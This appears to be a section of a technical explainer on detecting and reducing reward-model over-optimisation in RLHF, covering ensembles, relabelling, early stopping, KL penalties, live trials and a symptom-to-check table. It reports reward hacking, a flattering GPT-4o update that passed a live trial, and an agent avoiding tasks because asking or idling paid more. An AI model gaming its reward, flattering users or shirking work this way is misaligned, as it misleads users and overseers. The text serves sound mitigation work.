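**Several reward models.** An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and treats disagreement between them as a sign that the scores may be unreliable. A cautious version uses the lowest score. If three models give one response 0.9, 0.8 and −0.4 and another 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the first has the higher average, but the cautious version ranks the second higher. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested such methods in Gao and colleagues' setup and found that they reduced over-optimisation, including when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Aouad and colleagues cite later work in which ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it. An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share, such as a preference for longer responses learned from the same labels.

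**Fresh labels.** A team can have people label the current policy's outputs, then retrain the reward model on those labels. At Meta, adding the December 2024 batch raised the reward model's accuracy from 61.9% to 74.2% on held-out pairs from that batch and from 54.6% to 66.9% on live chats, without lowering it on older data. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that over-optimisation tends to shrink with each round of relabelling, though the gains diminish. Restarting each round from the original policy was reliable but limited how far the policy could develop. Continuing from a policy that had already over-optimised often failed to correct the problem.

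**Early stopping.** In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, the reference rating peaked at 803 and ended at 501, so stopping at the peak would have avoided a drop of about 300 points. Averaged over the eight matched settings, ratings fell from their peak by 60 points with direct judges and 130 with reasoning judges. Training may need to stop sooner for larger policies, since with reasoning judges the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one around step 320. Finding the peak requires a measure that training doesn't use, such as regular human comparisons. Because ratings are noisy, the highest of many is partly due to luck, so the chosen version needs a fresh test.

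**Stronger KL penalties** often only slow training down. Gao and colleagues found that true quality depended only on how far the policy had moved, so a penalty had the same effect as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Raychev and colleagues varied the equivalent coefficient in DPO, and the peak reference rating was 357 with the strongest setting and 1,122 with the weakest. Those runs lasted only 260 steps, so they may have ended before the weakly constrained policy began to decline. A penalty that is too weak may therefore look better until late in training.

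### Live trials and expert review

After training, the reward model's own score is the least useful evidence. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends new human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. A reward model is well calibrated if, when it predicts a 75% chance that people will prefer a response, they choose that response 75% of the time. This check is worth repeating on the final policy's outputs, where the predictions are most likely to be too confident.

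When people compare two versions over a whole conversation, the conversation history can favour one of them. Nie and colleagues avoid this by randomly choosing which version's reply continues the chat, regardless of which one the annotator preferred.

In a live trial, Meta typically gives the old and new versions 10% of traffic each for a week. It calculates engagement depth only over people who used the characters at all, so the average can rise when light users leave. If 50 people chat for ten minutes and 50 for two, the average is six minutes. If half the light users then leave, it rises to 7.3 minutes, although nobody chats for longer. Engagement breadth would fall, so the two metrics need to be reported together.

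A week-long trial misses harm that appears later, problems too rare to move an average, and anything users enjoy that is bad for them. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update did well in its live trial, although some expert testers had felt that something was off. Experts can look for a particular failure. Meta's staff and specialists hold mildly adversarial conversations to see whether a character follows its instructions, and the rate of violations fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Expert review covers few conversations, so it is best to turn one tester's concern into a measurable test before the release decision.

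### From symptom to next check

A bad habit can have causes other than the reward model. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that their reward model scored, but the average number of emojis per response rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The policy was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. The table lists common symptoms, each with a likely cause and a check that could confirm it.

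| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model is accurate, but its score barely rises in training | Little spread among the policy's responses, or too strong a KL penalty | Score 16 responses per prompt and compare their spread with the scoring noise |
| The reward model does well on benchmarks, but the policy doesn't improve | The reward model comes from a different base model or different prompts | Have people compare pairs of the policy's own responses |
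| Responses keep getting longer | The reward model favours length | Measure accuracy on pairs where people preferred the shorter response |
| The score rises while human ratings fall | Over-optimisation | Have people compare the current policy with earlier saved versions |
| The win rate is unusually high on one source of prompts and low on another | Overfitting to the reward model's training data | Collect human comparisons on both sources and try a smaller update |
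| Accuracy falls on the newest comparisons | The policy or its users have changed | Label current outputs, retrain, and test on a later batch |
| Many responses share an opening or phrase | The phrase raises the score | Remove the phrase and score the responses again |
| A habit grows although the reward model can't see it | The policy copies earlier messages | Remove the habit from the training conversations |
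| The policy asks more questions or acts less often | Avoiding the task earns more than trying and failing, as with Cursor's agent | Compare the average reward for acting, asking and doing nothing |
| Live metrics improve but experts are uneasy | Users like something that harms them | Write a test for the suspected behaviour and delay the release until it has run |
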